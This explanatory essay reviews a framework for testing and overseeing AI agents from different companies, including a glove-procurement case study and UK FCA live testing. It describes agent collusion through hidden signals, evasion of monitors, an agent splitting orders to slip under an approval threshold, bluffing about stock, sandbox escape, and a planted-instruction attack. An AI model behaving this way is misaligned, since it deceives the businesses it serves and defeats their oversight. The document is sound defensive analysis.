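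Which checks can detect collusion depends on how the agents collude. If they discuss prices openly, their messages are enough to detect it. If they only react to each other's prices, their written reasoning may show that they expect a rival to match any price cut. Agents could also hide signals in their choice of words or the timing of their bids. The institute warns against training an agent on monitoring results, since the agent might learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it.

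The framework's example of a shared resource is a daily pool of credits for an online service. If ten agents share 1,000 credits and each needs 100, but one takes 400, the other nine have 600 left for tasks that require 900. The nine can't fix this by using less, because the tenth can take whatever they leave. The framework therefore lists no controls for a single company to apply alone. In GovSim, a simulation of shared resources such as fisheries, language models with neutral instructions usually used up the resource quickly, although they could have preserved it.

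A quota of 100 credits per agent would solve the problem if every agent had the same needs and the software could tell which agents belonged to whom. The framework also suggests automatic limits on total use, with secret trigger levels so that agents can't game them. The secrecy conflicts with the approach in *Institutional AI*, which uses a public rule file against collusion so that outsiders can check every penalty. A platform could publish the rule and its consequences but disclose the exact trigger only to an auditor.

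### Testing in stages

The institute's 2025 report sets out four stages of testing: simple simulations, a sandbox (a realistic but isolated test environment), a limited pilot, and full use with monitoring. Reid and colleagues want each stage to confirm the findings of the one before it. If agents fail in 1% of sandbox runs but 5% of pilot orders, the company should find out why before it expands the pilot.

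Several methods can supply evidence at more than one stage. Besides running simulations, testers can study the agents' messages, actions and stated reasoning. A second language model can search these records for misunderstandings, as long as testers first check its judgements against people's. Testers can also compare the group of agents with a benchmark, such as a single agent or a human team, to see whether the group performs better. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately withhold information, break a tool or insert a faulty agent, finds rare failures faster than repeating ordinary runs.

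Reid and colleagues use an example of two purchasing agents in one company to show why the whole system needs to be scored. One agent has to keep products in stock. The other has to preserve cash and introduces an approval threshold for large orders. The first agent then splits its purchases into orders of $9,999, just below the threshold, and the company loses its bulk discounts. Both agents still meet their targets, so a test that scored each one separately would pass both.

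To allow for differences between a simulation and real use, they suggest multiplying the observed failure rate by a safety factor. A rate of 2% and a factor of three would give an estimate of 6%. This does not work when a test finds no failures, because any multiple of zero is zero. The tester should then start from the highest failure rate that is plausible given the results. An agent with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, so after 300 clean runs a cautious tester would start from 1%, and a factor of three would raise the estimate to 3%.

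These methods assume that one organisation controls all the agents. The framework extends them to the middle tier with joint tests, in which companies bring their agents to a common sandbox and share the results. If the other company's agent isn't available, a company can test against stand-ins, such as copies of its own agent. Testing against copies can be misleading, since Qwen3-Max buyers in Liang and Xu's experiment did far better against copies of themselves than against other companies' models.

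A sandbox also needs safeguards, because an agent may find a way out of it. The security firm Zenity Labs planted instructions that made an agent open a new chat connection and accept messages through it from an attacker's account. A joint sandbox should therefore contain no real passwords or payment details and block all connections except those on an approved list. Testers should try to break out of the sandbox before they run agents in it.

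### Procurement and fulfilment agents under a standing agreement

The framework mentions a procurement agent that deals with a supplier's fulfilment agent but does not work through the case. Suppose a chain of dental clinics buys gloves under a one-year contract. Each week, its procurement agent orders about $8,000 worth, with a limit of $10,000. The supplier's agent confirms the stock, the delivery date and a price within an agreed range. The numbers and thresholds in this example are illustrative, since the framework sets none.

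Two known companies with a contract belong in the middle tier. But if the supplier's agent hires a haulier it finds on the open web, that link belongs in the open tier. The contract should either forbid such hires or make the supplier responsible for the haulier.

The companies can then list likely failures and assign each control:

| Possible failure | Control | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| One agent means arrival on Friday and the other means dispatch | A shared definition and a required arrival time | Both companies |
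| The clinics lower the spending limit, but their agent uses the old one | A check of the current limit when the order becomes binding | The clinics |
| The supplier's agent invents a shortage to raise the price | A signed stock figure, open to audit | The supplier signs and an auditor checks |
| The supplier's agent promises the same boxes to two customers | A reservation when it confirms an order | The supplier |
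| A product note contains instructions that change the order | Software that takes orders only from fixed fields | Both companies |

Each company first tests its own agent against several varied stand-ins for the other company's agent. The two real agents then meet in a sandbox with copies of the ordering and stock systems, using the same models, prompts and tools as they will in live operation. Testers change the spending limit during a negotiation, delay a stock update and plant instructions in a product note. They record whether the agents reached a deal and whether the companies would accept the final terms.

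Passing many runs is not enough to release the agents. Even after 3,000 runs without a failure, the failure rate could plausibly be 0.1%. A safety factor of three raises that to 0.3%, which means a 14% chance of at least one failure over 52 weekly orders. Ordinary software that rejects any order above $10,000 protects the spending limit better than more simulations would. The runs are more useful for finding misunderstandings and bluffs that a simple check can't catch.

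The companies could agree to start a pilot only if the limit check blocked every excessive order in the sandbox, both companies could reconstruct each test order from their combined records, and staff could stop either agent. For the first month, the pilot might cover two clinics, and a person would approve every order. For the next two months, the agents could commit to orders without approval, but the supplier would wait a day before shipping. The companies would extend the system to all clinics only if the pilot's results matched the sandbox results.

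The right to cancel during that day needs limits. Suppose that in one week out of four, another supplier offers the same gloves for $400 less. Clinics that could cancel for any reason would switch in those weeks, saving an average of $100 per order, and the original supplier would have reserved stock for nothing. The contract could allow free cancellation when an agent exceeded its authority or the two statements of terms differed, and charge a fee otherwise.

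Once the system is in full use, the companies should track late deliveries, cancelled orders and differences between the agents' statements of terms. They should also compare what the agents claim with what happens. If the supplier's agent reports that only 500 boxes are left but the supplier ships 2,000 the next day, someone should ask whether a delivery arrived or the agent was bluffing. The clinics should occasionally get a price from another supplier to check that they aren't overpaying.

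An agent should be suspended at once if it places an order above the limit or connects to an unapproved system. For less serious problems, the companies could suspend automatic ordering after two mismatched statements in ten orders. If only 1% of orders normally have a mismatch, this rule would be triggered in 0.4% of sets of ten orders. If the rate rose to 20%, it would be triggered in 62% of sets.

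The clinics still need gloves during a suspension, so the contract should specify that staff take over ordering, that confirmed orders stand unless they exceeded an agent's authority, and that unconfirmed orders lapse. The framework recommends leaving some decisions to people so that they keep their skills. Clinic staff could do this by placing one order in ten by hand.

Before restarting, the companies should fix the cause and repeat the relevant joint tests. Reid and colleagues point out that new wording in a prompt or an added tool effectively creates a different agent, so the companies should also repeat the tests when either one changes its agent. The clinics can't see when the supplier makes such changes, so the contract has to require the supplier to notify them.

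### How well the evidence supports the framework

The framework is based on research and conversations with companies. The institute did not test whether companies that follow the framework have fewer failures, or measure what the controls cost. As of mid-2026, the institute had not yet seen organisations deliberately connect agents from different business functions through explicit protocols, so much of its evidence on conflicts between agents comes from simulations, often with older models.

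The experiments described earlier support some of these controls better than others. The written ban in *Institutional AI* had no reliable effect, so a clause about fair conduct may achieve little if companies only copy it into their agents' prompts. It could still help a victim claim compensation. In CoopEval, binding commitments worked better than reputation, at least in simple games.

The framework also excludes cases where a principal deliberately breaks the agreement. This is a serious gap for bargaining and collusion, because a supplier can tell its agent to bluff, and a seller that benefits from high prices can ignore signs of collusion. The signed records and outside checks would still be useful, but companies can't assume that the other side wants them to work.

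The framework's list of open problems includes the lack of good methods for testing groups of agents. Small changes and chance can alter the outcome, so testers need many runs, and the number of combinations grows quickly as agents are added. If ten companies each had one agent and tested every pair 300 times, they would need 13,500 runs. Each change to one company's agent would require another 2,700, and these tests would still miss problems that involve three or more agents. Shared test environments for agents from independent companies are still under development.

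Software from different vendors may also be incompatible, even when it nominally follows the same standard. Companies rarely publish their failures, so it is hard to know which tests matter most. Several checks for collusion rely on models that reason in readable language, and future training could make that reasoning harder to follow.

Financial supervisors could help fill the gap in testing. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs AI Live Testing for firms that are ready to use AI in live markets, and a separate sandbox for firms at an earlier stage. The regulator and Advai, an AI testing specialist, help Live Testing participants with evaluation, risk management and monitoring. The first group joined in October 2025 and included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The second began testing in April 2026 and includes Barclays, Experian, GoCardless and UBS, according to Financial Planning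 Today's *FCA selects more firms for AI Live Testing*.

The second group's projects include payments by AI agents, but the FCA's announcements mention no test in which one firm's agent deals with another's. A firm can learn from the scheme whether its payment agent works safely with real customers without learning how it would respond to a seller's agent that bluffs or changes its terms. Financial Reporter's *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing* reports that testing will finish by the end of 2026 and that an evaluation will follow in the first quarter of 2027. A later group could include two firms that agree to connect their agents, first in the sandbox and then for small payments that either firm can reverse.
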